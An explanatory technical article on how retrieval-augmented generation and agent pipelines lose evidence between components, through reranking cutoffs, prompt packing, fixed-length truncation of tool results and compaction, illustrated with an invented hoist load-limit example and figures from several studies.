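# Information held inside an AI pipeline but missing from its answer

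## What does it mean for a pipeline to hold information that its answer lacks?

Many AI systems answer questions using a pipeline of components, some of them language models and others ordinary code, that pass results to one another before the user sees an answer. The most familiar kind is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which one component searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Companies use RAG so that a model can answer from material outside its training data, such as internal policies or recent news.

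Some information is usually dropped at each handoff, the point where one component's output becomes another's input. A search may return a document that contradicts the final answer, or a checking step may mark the answer as doubtful, and the user may see neither. Such information is *held*, meaning that it is in some component's input, output or internal state and would bear on the answer if it got that far.

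### The components and what each hands on

Before any question arrives, an indexing program splits the documents into passages, or chunks, and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first of two processes, the second of which begins with the question.

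The *retriever* selects candidate documents from the whole collection. It compares the question's embedding with the stored ones, often adds a keyword search, and returns a ranked list. It has to be fast because the collection can be very large. In *TESSERA*, for example, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) split English Wikipedia into 15.5 million chunks. The *reranker* is a second, slower model that scores each candidate against the question and reorders the list so that only the top few go forward. Hua and colleagues rerank 50 chunks and keep three. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps five, and OpenAI's file-search tool keeps at most 20 by default.

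The next part of the pipeline is the *harness*, the code around a model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the external system that controls, among other things, what the model receives, which tools it may call and when validation runs. In a RAG pipeline, the harness puts the surviving passages and the question into a prompt. The prompt has to fit the *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at one time, and developers often set a much smaller limit to save money.

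The *answering model* receives the packed prompt and writes a draft. The prompt omits the rejected documents and the reranker's scores unless the harness adds them. A *verifier* then evaluates the draft, often by scoring it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a verifier that compares the draft with the reference passages and blocks any answer scoring below a threshold the customer sets. Its output record, documented in *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, contains a score between 0 and 1, the threshold, and an action, either "BLOCKED" or "NONE".

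A pipeline can also hold a record of how well its documents cover a question. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is asked about a laptop purchase for a contractor. The passages it retrieves cover employees and contain little about contractors, and the system records that coverage is poor. If no later component uses that record, the user gets an answer with no sign of the gap.

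### A correction at rank 12

In an invented example, a technician asks a company's assistant how much a certain hoist may lift. The retriever returns 20 documents. Nineteen (manuals, brochures, training slides) give the limit as 500 kg. The other is a correction notice in which the manufacturer lowers it to 400 kg. The reranker places the notice 12th, and the harness keeps only the top five documents, all of which give the old figure. The answering model writes "500 kg". The verifier scores this draft 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5, so the answer goes out.

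| Component | What it hands on | Where the correction is |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 20 ranked documents | In the list |
| Reranker | The same 20 in a new order | Rank 12 |
| Harness | A prompt with the top five | Absent |
| Answering model | A draft: 500 kg | Absent |
| Verifier | A score of 0.55, and a pass | Absent |

No component crashed or broke a rule. Yet a log of the run would contain the notice and a score barely above the threshold, and the technician never learns about either.

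### A counterfactual test for loss

The notice's presence somewhere in the pipeline does not prove that losing it affected the answer. One can test this by putting the missing item back at a later stage of the same run, holding everything else fixed, and rerunning the stages that follow. If the answer changes, the pipeline held the information and lost it. For the hoist, this means replacing the fifth document with the notice. If the model then writes "400 kg", or reports that its sources conflict, the loss happened between the reranker's list and the prompt.

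If the model still writes "500 kg", the notice may be irrelevant, or four documents may have outweighed it, in which case its information would have been lost again inside the answering model. Before calling the notice irrelevant, one would have to restore it again at a later step, for instance by asking the model to reconcile its draft with the notice.

Hua and colleagues ran the test on 715 questions for which a single stored chunk contained all the evidence and the model's prompt lacked it. They kept the first two chunks of each prompt and replaced the third with the missing one. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%, with 226 answers becoming correct and 16 becoming incorrect. To check whether any new passage would have had the same effect, they also tried another chunk of similar length from the same page, where one existed. That changed accuracy by only 2.1 points. The result is limited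 by the small size of the answering model (Qwen3.5-4B). It also mixes loss after retrieval with failure to retrieve, because for some questions the chunk was in the index but the retriever never returned it.

A second version of the test starts from wrong answers. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) sets *Y*(*a*, *d*) to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Here *a* = 1 means that he added the missing supporting text, and *d* = 1 means that he deleted passages that a checking model had labeled as not supporting the answer. The effect of restoring evidence is the average of *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0). Since he sampled only wrong answers, *Y*(0, 0) is always zero and the effect equals the share of answers repaired, which was 197 of 600, or 32.8%. In a separate sample, where he compared the real evidence with irrelevant text of the same length, the effect was 22.3 percentage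 points.

Du's four small answering models often disagreed about which failures responded to which edits. On questions with missing support, agreement on the full pattern of responses ranged from 54% to 69%. So whether an item counts as lost depends on both the item and the answering model.

The test also works in reverse, by deleting information. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that searches several times before it answers. When asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, the agent first found a passage that names Linda Lingle as governor but does not give her party. A model given only that passage could not answer, but the agent needed the name for its next search. Across 23,322 such observations, 35.7% involved a document that was useless by itself but whose deletion made the run worse. "Worse" includes weaker follow-up searches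 and extra steps as well as worse answers, and the share falls to 27.2% under another measure of a document's usefulness by itself. Even at the lower figure, showing a dropped document to a fresh model is a poor substitute for rerunning the pipeline with it.

Whether an answer has changed depends on more than its correctness. *CUE-R* (2026) removes, replaces or duplicates one piece of evidence at a time. It scores grounding and confidence separately from correctness, because an edit can worsen grounding and confidence while leaving the answer as it was. Restoring missing information can likewise leave the main figure the same but change the reply in a way that matters to the technician, as when "500 kg" becomes "500 kg, though a later notice gives 400".

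### What does not count as held and lost

It makes sense to count information as held by the pipeline only once it appears in the retriever's ranked list, since otherwise any system with web access would hold most of the web. If the retriever had never returned the notice, no later component could have passed it on. Barnett and colleagues distinguish content missing from the collection from content that ranks too low, that fails to reach the prompt, or that the model reads but does not use. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) also distinguishes evidence the retriever cannot reach from evidence the search never requests. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts, keeping a register of unresolved sub-questions cut missing-evidence failures from 382 to 234 with the retriever unchanged. Many of those failures therefore occurred because the system had not run the necessary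 searches.

A reranker also has to discard documents. It had to drop fifteen of the twenty hoist documents, and it was probably right to drop fourteen of them. A relevant passage is not always useful, and *Less is More for RAG* (2026) argues that redundant or conflicting passages can disturb the answer. Du's results support this, since removing the unsupportive passages corrected 162 of 1,190 wrong answers (13.6%). Developers face the same trade-off when they set a score threshold. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide warns that a higher threshold may exclude some useful chunks.

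An omission therefore counts as a loss only if repairing it makes the answer *better*, and someone has to judge whether it does. If the notice concerned a different model of hoist, restoring it might still change the answer to "400 kg", but ranking it low would have been correct.

A pipeline that leaves information out of its answer differs from a single model that misreports its own belief. A model's internal state may favour one answer while its text gives another, and researchers study that gap under the heading of honesty. The hoist case need not involve such a gap, since the answering model wrote what its five documents supported. Saying that the pipeline "held" the lower limit leaves open whether the pipeline as a whole *knew* it.

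### The arithmetic of survival

A piece of evidence has to get through every stage, so the survival rates multiply. Suppose that the retriever finds the needed evidence for 90% of questions. Of the evidence found, the reranker keeps 80%; of what it keeps, the harness gets 90% into the prompt; and of what the prompt contains, 85% makes it into the answer. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55.

Out of 1,000 questions, 900 have their evidence after retrieval, 720 after reranking, 648 in the prompt and about 551 in the answer. Each stage loses the evidence for at most 20% of the questions that still had it, but together the stages lose it for about 45% of all the questions.

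Multiplying the rates is valid only because each rate is conditional on the document having survived the earlier stages. Rates measured separately, on different questions, can't be multiplied this way, because a document that barely made the ranked list may also be one the answering model tends to overlook. For the same reason, raising the reranker's rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the total to 62% only if the extra documents it kept did as well in later stages as the others.

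Measured rates can be much lower than these. In an audit in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), the system selected a passage containing the reference answer for 221 of 250 questions, but only 103 of those passages were still in the packed prompt, or about 41% of all questions (0.88 × 0.47). These counts record only whether a string of text was present and don't measure answer quality. Retrieval scores would not have revealed the drop because, as *post-graph-rag* (2026) points out, recall measures only what the search found, not what happens on the way to the prompt.

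### Why accuracy hides the loss

A model often answers correctly even when the pipeline has lost the supporting evidence. Hua and colleagues traced 5,883 questions whose source page supported the reference answer. The evidence reached the answering model for 72.1% of them, but the model answered 79.9% correctly. It was right 90.7% of the time when the evidence was in the prompt. The model was right 54.0% of the time when the evidence was in a stored chunk but did not reach the prompt, and 39.9% of the time when none of the ten best chunks came from the source page.

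Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Sufficient Context* with an earlier generation of models, which answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the supplied text was not enough to answer from. They attribute most of these correct answers to memory from training. They also note that a model has even odds of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, has fewer options to guess from when choosing between two bands, and can sometimes infer what is missing between fragments.

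Let *s* be the share of questions whose evidence reaches the model, *p* the accuracy with it and *m* the accuracy without it. Then

accuracy = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

Take *s* = 0.648 from the example above, and borrow *p* = 0.907 and *m* = 0.54 from Hua and colleagues. Accuracy comes to about 78%, although the evidence is missing from 35% of prompts. Now suppose that an engineer repairs the packing step completely. Evidence in the prompt rises by 7 points, to 72%, and accuracy by less than 3. (This is only a sketch. It assumes that questions with and without their evidence are equally hard, and they may not be.)

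A model's memory helps when what it learned in training is still true, so it should help least with corrections, where the model is likely to remember the superseded claim. The restoration experiment by Hua and colleagues offers some indirect support. Putting the missing chunk back added 23 points on Natural Questions and 48 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts that a small model is less likely to have memorised. Neither benchmark specifically tests corrections, so applying this result to superseded facts is an inference.

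## Why does a contradicting document get ranked out of view?

In the hoist example, the correction notice ranked 12th and the harness kept only the top five documents. This can happen even when every component works correctly, because ranking models estimate how well a document matches a question, and a wrong document can match very well.

### Scores and the cutoff

A dense retriever computes one vector for the question *q* and, separately and in advance, one for each document *d*. Its score is usually their dot product,

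*s*(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*),

where *E* is the embedding model. The document's vector has to serve every question anyone might ask, so a single sentence about a new load limit has little influence on the vector of a long bulletin. Keyword search works differently. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

The reranker takes the question and one candidate together as a single input, so it can compare them word by word. Processing every document this way would be too slow for a whole collection. After reranking, the harness keeps the first *k* candidates and drops the rest.

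*Recall at k* is the share of the needed documents that appear in the first *k* places. When one document is enough to answer a question, it is the share of questions with such a document in the first *k* places. For the hoist question, recall is 0 at *k* = 5 and 1 at *k* = 12. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues tested six dense retrievers on ordinary factual questions over 2.7 million passages in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025). Recall at 10 ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, so even the best retriever left about a quarter of the needed passages outside the top ten.

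### A question with a false premise

Developers usually train relevance models on pairs of questions and passages with relevance labels. A label records whether a passage suits the question, not whether it corrects a mistake in the question. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks, "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" A blog post that describes a supposed mechanism fits this question closely because it uses the same words and answers the "how". A report of a trial that found no benefit shares the topic but explains no mechanism, because there is none to explain. Nothing in this training teaches the model to rank the report first.

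Training data rarely corrects for the tendency to rank contradicting documents low. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level retrieval, notes that most existing datasets emphasise evidence that supports the query. It includes a separate task for finding contradictions, for example by identifying the section of a vehicle rulebook that a design violates.

Standard evaluations can also hide the problem. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) scores the same search results twice, once for conventional relevance and once for whether the passages support the answer. The order of the systems could change substantially when passages on which the two scores disagreed had helped some systems more than others. A developer who picks a retriever by its relevance score may therefore pick one that is worse at finding passages that support the answer.

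### Length, position and wording

A document's rank depends partly on features unrelated to its claims. Fayyaz and colleagues took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For each question, they built two versions of a document that both contained the answer but differed in one feature. For the question of which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to, one version was only the sentence naming *The Simpsons*, and the other was that sentence followed by more of the article.

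In tests of 250 questions each, the retrievers scored a document higher if it was shorter, had the answer at the start, or spelled a name as the question did. Repeating the name also raised the score, though less strongly.

A further test combined these features against the answer. One document was short, repeated the name and lacked the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. This was a stress test, and few real documents are built so awkwardly, so the figures don't estimate how often retrieval fails in practice, but they do indicate which documents are at risk. For example, a safety bulletin would be at a disadvantage against a brochure headed with the product name and "500 kg" if the bulletin opened with a distribution list, used the hoist's part number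 instead of its name and gave the new limit in the fourth paragraph.

### Indifference to contradiction

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, ran the opposite experiment, keeping the document but flipping one claim. For example, where a text said that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal, a language model rewrote the sentence to say that the count often stays high. They produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents and compared the scores within each pair for the same query.

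Two dense retrievers scored the original higher in 56.0% and 52.2% of pairs, close to a coin toss, and the two scores were nearly identical. BM25 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, and in 84% of those where the edit changed less than 2% of the text. (The edits probably removed words that the queries used.)

On this evidence, dense retrievers are barely sensitive to contradiction, so they do not push contradicting documents down. But a contradicting document can still be lost because it is outnumbered. Suppose the 20 hoist documents all score alike, so their order is random. The single notice then has a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%, of reaching the top five. With two notices among the 20, the chance that at least one gets there is still only about 45%.

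The near-chance figures may partly reflect a weakness in the test. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs to see whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim. One said it had in 88% of pairs, and the other said 58%. If many edited documents still support both versions, their scores should be close.

### When the model already favours an answer

Retrievers start out as language models, which carry facts from their training. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether those facts affect the ranking. One of their questions asks for the citizenship of Mukul Roy. They first measured how strongly the model inside each retriever favoured the known answer over a random alternative:

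*x* = log *p*(India) − log *p*(Bulgaria).

Then they compared the retrieval scores of "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with "Bulgaria" in place of "India". The question names neither country, and both sentences address it equally well. Across eight retrievers, the sentence with the likely answer scored higher in 62.5% to 94.6% of pairs, and its advantage grew with *x* (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52).

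A bias towards India does no harm here, since India is correct. It is more of a problem in the second test, which compared "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" with "Mukul Roy died in India". The latter names the likely answer but does not address the question. The off-topic sentence scored higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of pairs. So when a fact has changed since training, a passage that mentions the old answer in passing can outrank one that states the new answer outright.

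These rates come from one-line template sentences, and Avigad and colleagues kept only examples where the model already favoured the known answer. The effect went in the same direction with natural passages. On questions with several correct answers, every retriever tended to rank evidence for the familiar answers higher.

Both this study and the one on flipped claims tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It scored the familiar answer higher in 94.6% of pairs in this study, but scored the original document higher in only 56.0% of pairs in the flipped-claim study. These results are compatible because changing a name in a six-word sentence alters most of what the vector encodes, while flipping a claim in a full document alters little of it. Abrishamchian and colleagues also did not check whether the models had learned the original claims. The bias should therefore matter most for short passages about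 well-known facts. It probably does not affect the hoist case, because a model is unlikely to have learned one company's load limits.

### Biased questions, measured

Liu and colleagues built a test set called Biased-NQ by having a language model rewrite 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of real search queries. A third of the rewritten questions presuppose a wrong entity, as in "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?" Another third contain a false claim about the topic, such as that Steve Jobs still runs Apple. The last third have an unrelated sentence attached, such as one about mantis shrimp. The rewriting doesn't change the correct answer to any question.

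They compared an ordinary reranker with one of their own, CoRM-RAG. To train it, they had a larger model answer several biased versions of each training question, using one document at a time. Each document's target score was the share of versions the model answered correctly with that document, so four out of five gave a score of 0.8. They then trained a reranker of ordinary size to predict these scores. It runs about as fast as the one they compared it with (215 against 210 milliseconds).

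The retriever's top 100 included a passage with the correct answer for 2,728 of the questions. On those questions, the standard reranker put such a passage in the top five 66.8% of the time, and CoRM-RAG did so 77.8% of the time. The standard reranker put one first 36.5% of the time, and CoRM-RAG did so 48.3% of the time.

The gap cannot be credited entirely to resisting false premises, because the rerankers also trained on different data. The standard one learned from general web-search data, while CoRM-RAG trained on questions from the same source as the test. A third reranker, with the standard design but trained on the biased questions, separates the two influences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

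| Reranker | Plain questions | Biased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| Standard design, trained on biased questions | 54.3 | 48.0 |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9 | 52.6 |

New training data alone accounted for 7.1 of the 11.7 points gained on biased questions, and it helped just as much on plain ones. CoRM-RAG's method reduced the drop in accuracy from plain to biased questions from 6.3 points to 1.3. The advantage was smaller when Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, with accuracy falling by 6.7 points under CoRM-RAG and 8.7 under a standard reranker.

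In this test, a passage counted as "corrective" if it contained the right answer, even if it did not address the user's mistake. Getting such a passage into the prompt may not be enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that false presuppositions in health questions often outweighed helpful documents the model had been given.

### Agents that choose what to open

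A research agent runs many searches and writes a report from what it finds. Evidence can drop out at two more points here, when the agent chooses which results to open and when it decides to stop. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, audited a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 contested claims, each with a fixed pool of supporting and opposing documents. They ran the agent on each claim three times with the supporting documents ranked first and three times with the opposing ones first, for a total of 216 runs in 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same query and used the same random numbers, so only the order differed at the outset.

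Each document had a score from −1 (opposes the claim) to +1 (supports it). After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, this average fell in a different category (for, against or neutral) from the average of the whole pool. The order also affected later searches, because the agent wrote its queries in light of what it had already read. By the fourth search, the two runs had issued different queries in 63.9% of pairs.

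Search engines rarely sort results so cleanly by stance, so 0.58 is higher than you should expect in ordinary use. Still, it shows that a contradicting document can appear a few places down in the results and never be opened.

The evidence on early stopping is weaker. All 216 runs had exactly four searches, so Xiao and colleagues studied stopping in 4,800 separate runs on questions from medical reviews. When the agents could choose when to stop, they stopped after about five of the ten rounds allowed. Xiao and colleagues also measured how consistently an effect recurred when they repeated the same question, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. The effect of the agent's choice of documents scored 0.68, while the effect of its stopping scored only 0.10. Stopping early leaves documents unread, but these runs do not show that it reliably biases the evidence on a given question.

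### Rewriting the question and searching again

Many pipelines have a language model rephrase the question before the search. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tried this on the paired documents of Fayyaz and colleagues. Simple rephrasing cut the measured bias by 54%. Their measure, however, was the *t*-statistic:

*t* = average score difference ÷ standard error.

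The statistic shrinks when the difference shrinks, but also when the scores become noisier. Much of the improvement seems to have been noise, because the scores depended more on answer position and repetition after rephrasing. When several biases were combined, the three retrievers reported ranked between 0.0% and 3.6% of pairs correctly after rephrasing.

Searching with an imaginary passage, written by a model to answer the question, helped more. The best result was 20.0%, or 26.0% after Goyal and colleagues also trained the model on the source article, which a real pipeline could not do without already knowing which article it needed. The method is risky for corrections because the passage comes from the model's memory. If a fact has been superseded, the passage would probably contain the old answer and retrieve documents that repeat it.

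A pipeline can also search again using its draft answer. For the hoist, a query that includes "500 kg" might well match a notice saying that 400 kg replaces 500 kg. *CounterRefine* (2026) reports that such a search can find a decisive passage that the first one missed. When the second search did harm, it had usually found a nearby but different fact, such as another date or milestone, which replaced a correct answer.

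Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, go further by searching for contradictions separately. Their biomedical system takes 100 keyword results when looking for support and 1,000 when looking for contradiction. From the larger set, it keeps sentences that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of", and a classifier picks out those that contradict the claim. The output has separate places for up to three supporting and three contradicting papers, so neither kind can displace the other.

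On contradictions, this design had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.750, compared with 0.023 for a more complex method built on dense retrieval. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. But the negation filter would miss the hoist notice, because "the limit is 400 kg" contains no negation.

### What a larger k costs

The simplest remedy is to keep more documents. On Biased-NQ, the standard reranker had to keep ten to match CoRM-RAG with five, and the hoist notice would have been kept only if the limit were at least twelve. Longer prompts cost more and bring in more unhelpful text, which can spoil answers, as Du's deletions showed. Keeping more of the retrieved documents also can't help when the retriever has missed the one that matters. For 882 of the 3,610 Biased-NQ questions (24%), no passage with the answer was in the top 100.

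### Contradicting documents that deserve a low rank

Rankers are used to filter out documents, and many documents that contradict the rest are wrong or out of date. *SciRerankBench* (2025), a test of rerankers on scientific questions, treats on-topic passages with incorrect information as noise that a good reranker should reject. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to their short, repetitive document, the retrievers scored it above the real evidence in every pair. GPT-4o models answered less accurately with the false document than with no document.

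Whether to promote contradicting documents therefore depends on how often they are right. Suppose 100 questions each have a contradicting document among the candidates, and that document is a valid correction for 20 questions and mistaken for the other 80. Promoting it every time could repair at most 20 answers and would put a misleading passage into 80 prompts. If just a third of those passages turned a correct answer into a wrong one, promotion would do more harm than good. With the proportions reversed, it would easily do more good than harm. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Abrishamchian and colleagues measured these proportions in a real collection, and they surely vary. Valid corrections should make up a far larger share of the contradicting documents in a manufacturer's own document store than on the open web.

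The wording of two conflicting documents rarely shows which is right, but their dates may help. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) reranks health abstracts with a score that combines similarity to the question, a penalty for resembling other candidates, and a term for the year of publication. The penalty would do little to help the hoist notice, because it relies on embeddings, and a dense model would give the notice an embedding close to those of the manuals it corrects. The year term would lift the notice above the older manuals, but it would do the same for any new brochure that still printed the old limit.

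## What does the surrounding software delete before the model reads it?

A better reranker might have put the hoist notice third instead of 12th, but the notice could still fail to reach the answering model. The harness has to turn the selected documents into a prompt, and they often contain more text than the prompt can hold.

Harnesses remove text at three main points: when they fit selected passages into a prompt of limited size, when they shorten long results from tools such as database queries, and when they replace the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. The model receives only what remains, often with no sign that anything is missing.

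### Packing passages into a prompt

Hua and colleagues followed evidence all the way from the original web page to the prompt. For each question, a grading model read the Wikipedia page behind the reference answer and quoted the fragments that supported it. They then looked for those exact fragments in the text extracted from the page, in the stored chunks, among the retriever's 100 candidates, among the 50 that the reranker scored, and in the three chunks that went into the prompt. The page supported the answer for 5,883 questions, and the fragments reached the prompt for 59.5% of them. (Their higher figure of 72.1% for the same questions presumably does not require a verbatim match.)

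For 972 questions (16.5%), the fragments were in stored chunks but dropped out later. The retriever's 100 candidates lacked them for 362 questions, and the reranker's pool of 50 lacked them for another 110. For the remaining 500, the fragments reached the reranker but missed the top three. In their restoration experiment, Hua and colleagues put back chunks of this kind.

For a further 20.3% of questions, no stored chunk contained the fragments word for word. Much of this was harmless reformatting, since a looser search that ignored case, punctuation, spacing and word order found most of the ordinary prose. But the program that extracts text from web pages lost 16% of the quoted table cells and 44% of the quoted table captions, compared with 1% of paragraph fragments. For example, the page for the film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* lists its two producers as bullet points in the "Produced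 by" cell of a table. The extractor left that cell empty, and the answering model named the director instead. Of the cells that survived, 31% were in chunks that lacked the column headers that explain them.

The retriever didn't return the producers' names, so the pipeline never held them if only retrieved text counts, but it did have a pointer to the page that gives them. For 92.7% of the supported questions, the ten best chunks came from pages that included the right one, so the harness could have reread that page.

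TESSERA, the method Hua and colleagues propose, reopens those pages, splits them into small units such as a single table row, and attaches the page title, section heading and column headers to each unit. The units that best match the question then replace the third chunk. Accuracy on the 715 questions from the restoration experiment rose from 49.1% to 65.0%, about half the gain from restoring the right chunk. Across three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points with no increase in prompt length. Making room for four times as much text, with no other change, added only about two points.

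The audit in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, which the system's own developers carried out, isolates the packing step. Packing had lost the reference answer in 118 of 221 cases, and repaired packing code, with room for 8,000 tokens, kept it in all 221. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

These counts depend on the rule used to search for the answer. The original rule accepted any matching string of characters, so "art" would count as present in a prompt that contained "party". A rerun in October 2026 required whole words and found 130 losses in 219 cases, again with none after the repair. The looser rule had probably hidden some losses. Neither rule checks whether the surviving text supports the answer, so "400" would count as present even in a prompt with nothing about a load limit. The developers also built the test set themselves and no longer have the item-by-item record of the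 original repaired run.

### Cutting tool results at a fixed length

Agents get much of their information from tools, and a tool can return far more text than a developer wants in the prompt. The simplest fix is to keep the first few thousand characters and discard the rest. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured how this affected their own agent. The agent reads Linux kernel traces, which are detailed logs of operating-system activity, and names the container (an isolated environment for running a program) that caused a fault.

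In one study, the harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each tool result. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and every cut result became invalid JSON. JSON is a text format that stores data in named fields and ends with closing brackets, so cutting it at a fixed length removes those brackets and whatever fields came last.

Suppose that a field starts at character *a* and ends at character *b*, and the harness cuts at character *L*. The share of the field that survives is

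min(1, max(0, (*L* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*))).

This expression cuts the field at the same point whatever it contains. If one list fills the first 5,000 characters and a second fills the next 4,000, a cut at 6,000 leaves a quarter of the second list. If the first list then grows by 1,000 characters, the cut removes all of the second list, even though it hasn't changed.

The trace tool returned two lists. The first covered containers started during the trace, and the second covered containers that were already running. In 742 calls with cut results, the first list reached the model 99.3% of the time and the second 4.7% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues also replayed the cut on a 33,370-character trace result from a real deployment with 21 containers. The harness delivered 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, where the faulty container appeared.

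The largest prompt in the 720 runs filled 5.75% of the context window, so the deletions were not due to a lack of space. A developer reading the logs would probably not have noticed them either, because an ordinary run log records the text the harness delivered, not the text the tool produced.

Cutting is the first of five boundaries where Sehgal and colleagues looked for losses. Their agent splits an investigation into subtasks, gives each to a separate worker, and combines the workers' reports in a final step.

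| Boundary | What can go wrong | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to model | The harness cuts long results | 34% of results cut, all left invalid |
| Reading to acting | A step limit stops a worker early | 51% of 554 workers stopped exactly at the limit |
| One turn to the next | The harness drops old turns, or resends them at a cost | In one comparison, a higher history limit raised use from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens |
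| Worker to final verdict | A worker does not pass on its results | 98 of the 554 workers passed on nothing |
| One run to the next | Nothing carries over | Not measured, since they switched this off on purpose |

The final step cannot tell whether a worker found nothing or found something and did not pass it on. Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake, as it is with survival rates measured on different questions.

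Widely used software makes the same kind of cut. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks. One function in langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three frameworks do not cut tool output at all, so only the context window limits it. Another cuts only its own diagnostic data. The seventh has a component that cuts only at line breaks and reports the cut.

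A row-aware cut applies the same idea to JSON by removing whole records and leaving the structure intact. Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results through this method and a fixed-length cut. The fixed-length cut broke every result over the limit, while the row-aware cut broke none and kept every field. It still omits some records when a list is too long, so it could drop the one that matters.

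### Does the cut cause wrong answers?

In the 720 runs, accuracy followed the same split as delivery. The agent found 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the faulty process had started during the trace, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was already running. The missing list may explain the gap, but the two kinds of faults may also differ in difficulty. Sehgal and colleagues also added two new analysis tools when they fixed the cutting, so a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of the missing list.

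They therefore put the old defects back into the repaired harness one at a time, keeping the model, tools and task unchanged. One configuration restored the fixed-length cut. Another restored the cut and reversed the order of the fields, so the list naming the faulty container came last and the cut deleted it. They wrote down their predictions beforehand and expected accuracy to fall. The table gives results for faults that started during the trace, and the last four columns show medians per run.

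| Configuration | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 |

Accuracy did not fall. The container's name was missing from every listing the agent received, but the container accounted for 14% of all activity in the trace, so it appeared near the top of every sorted table the agent made. The agent did extra work instead, as tool calls rose by 43% and computations doubled in the reversed configuration. *Yield*, the number of findings recorded divided by the number of computations run, fell from 11 ÷ 18 to 11 ÷ 36. The agent recorded 11 findings in all three of the 15-run configurations, so yield fell only because it ran more computations.

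A model's memory can hide a retrieval failure in the same way. If an agent can get a fact from a second source, it can still answer correctly after losing the first, and a test of final answers will miss the loss. The cut should do more harm when the culprit appears in only one field, but Sehgal and colleagues had trouble testing this. In three early attempts, the agent failed even with complete results, so they couldn't measure the harm from the cut.

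The experiment got further with the trace from the real deployment. The agent named the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were few runs. If the cut made no difference, three successes among the eleven runs would all occur with the repaired harness by chance about 12% of the time (20 of 165 possible arrangements).

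The experiment shows that this cut destroys data and that it made the agent do more work. The cut is still only correlated with the large accuracy gap in the original 720 runs. All of these results come from one harness and one type of task.

### Compaction and the OpenClaw inbox

In compaction, when a conversation approaches a set length, the harness uses a model to summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Broken JSON can trigger an error, but the summary is fluent text that no format check will reject.

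Rahman's *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) illustrates how little a format check can catch. The study put 60 cases based on consumer complaints through three model stages: decision, audit and escalation. Compressed, incomplete or conflicting evidence made every stage less successful, but correctly formatted output became, if anything, more common. The audit stage flagged the damage in every well-formed output, yet the escalation stage never recovered from it. The evidence is limited because Rahman used one model in a single run and took these outcomes from the model's own output.

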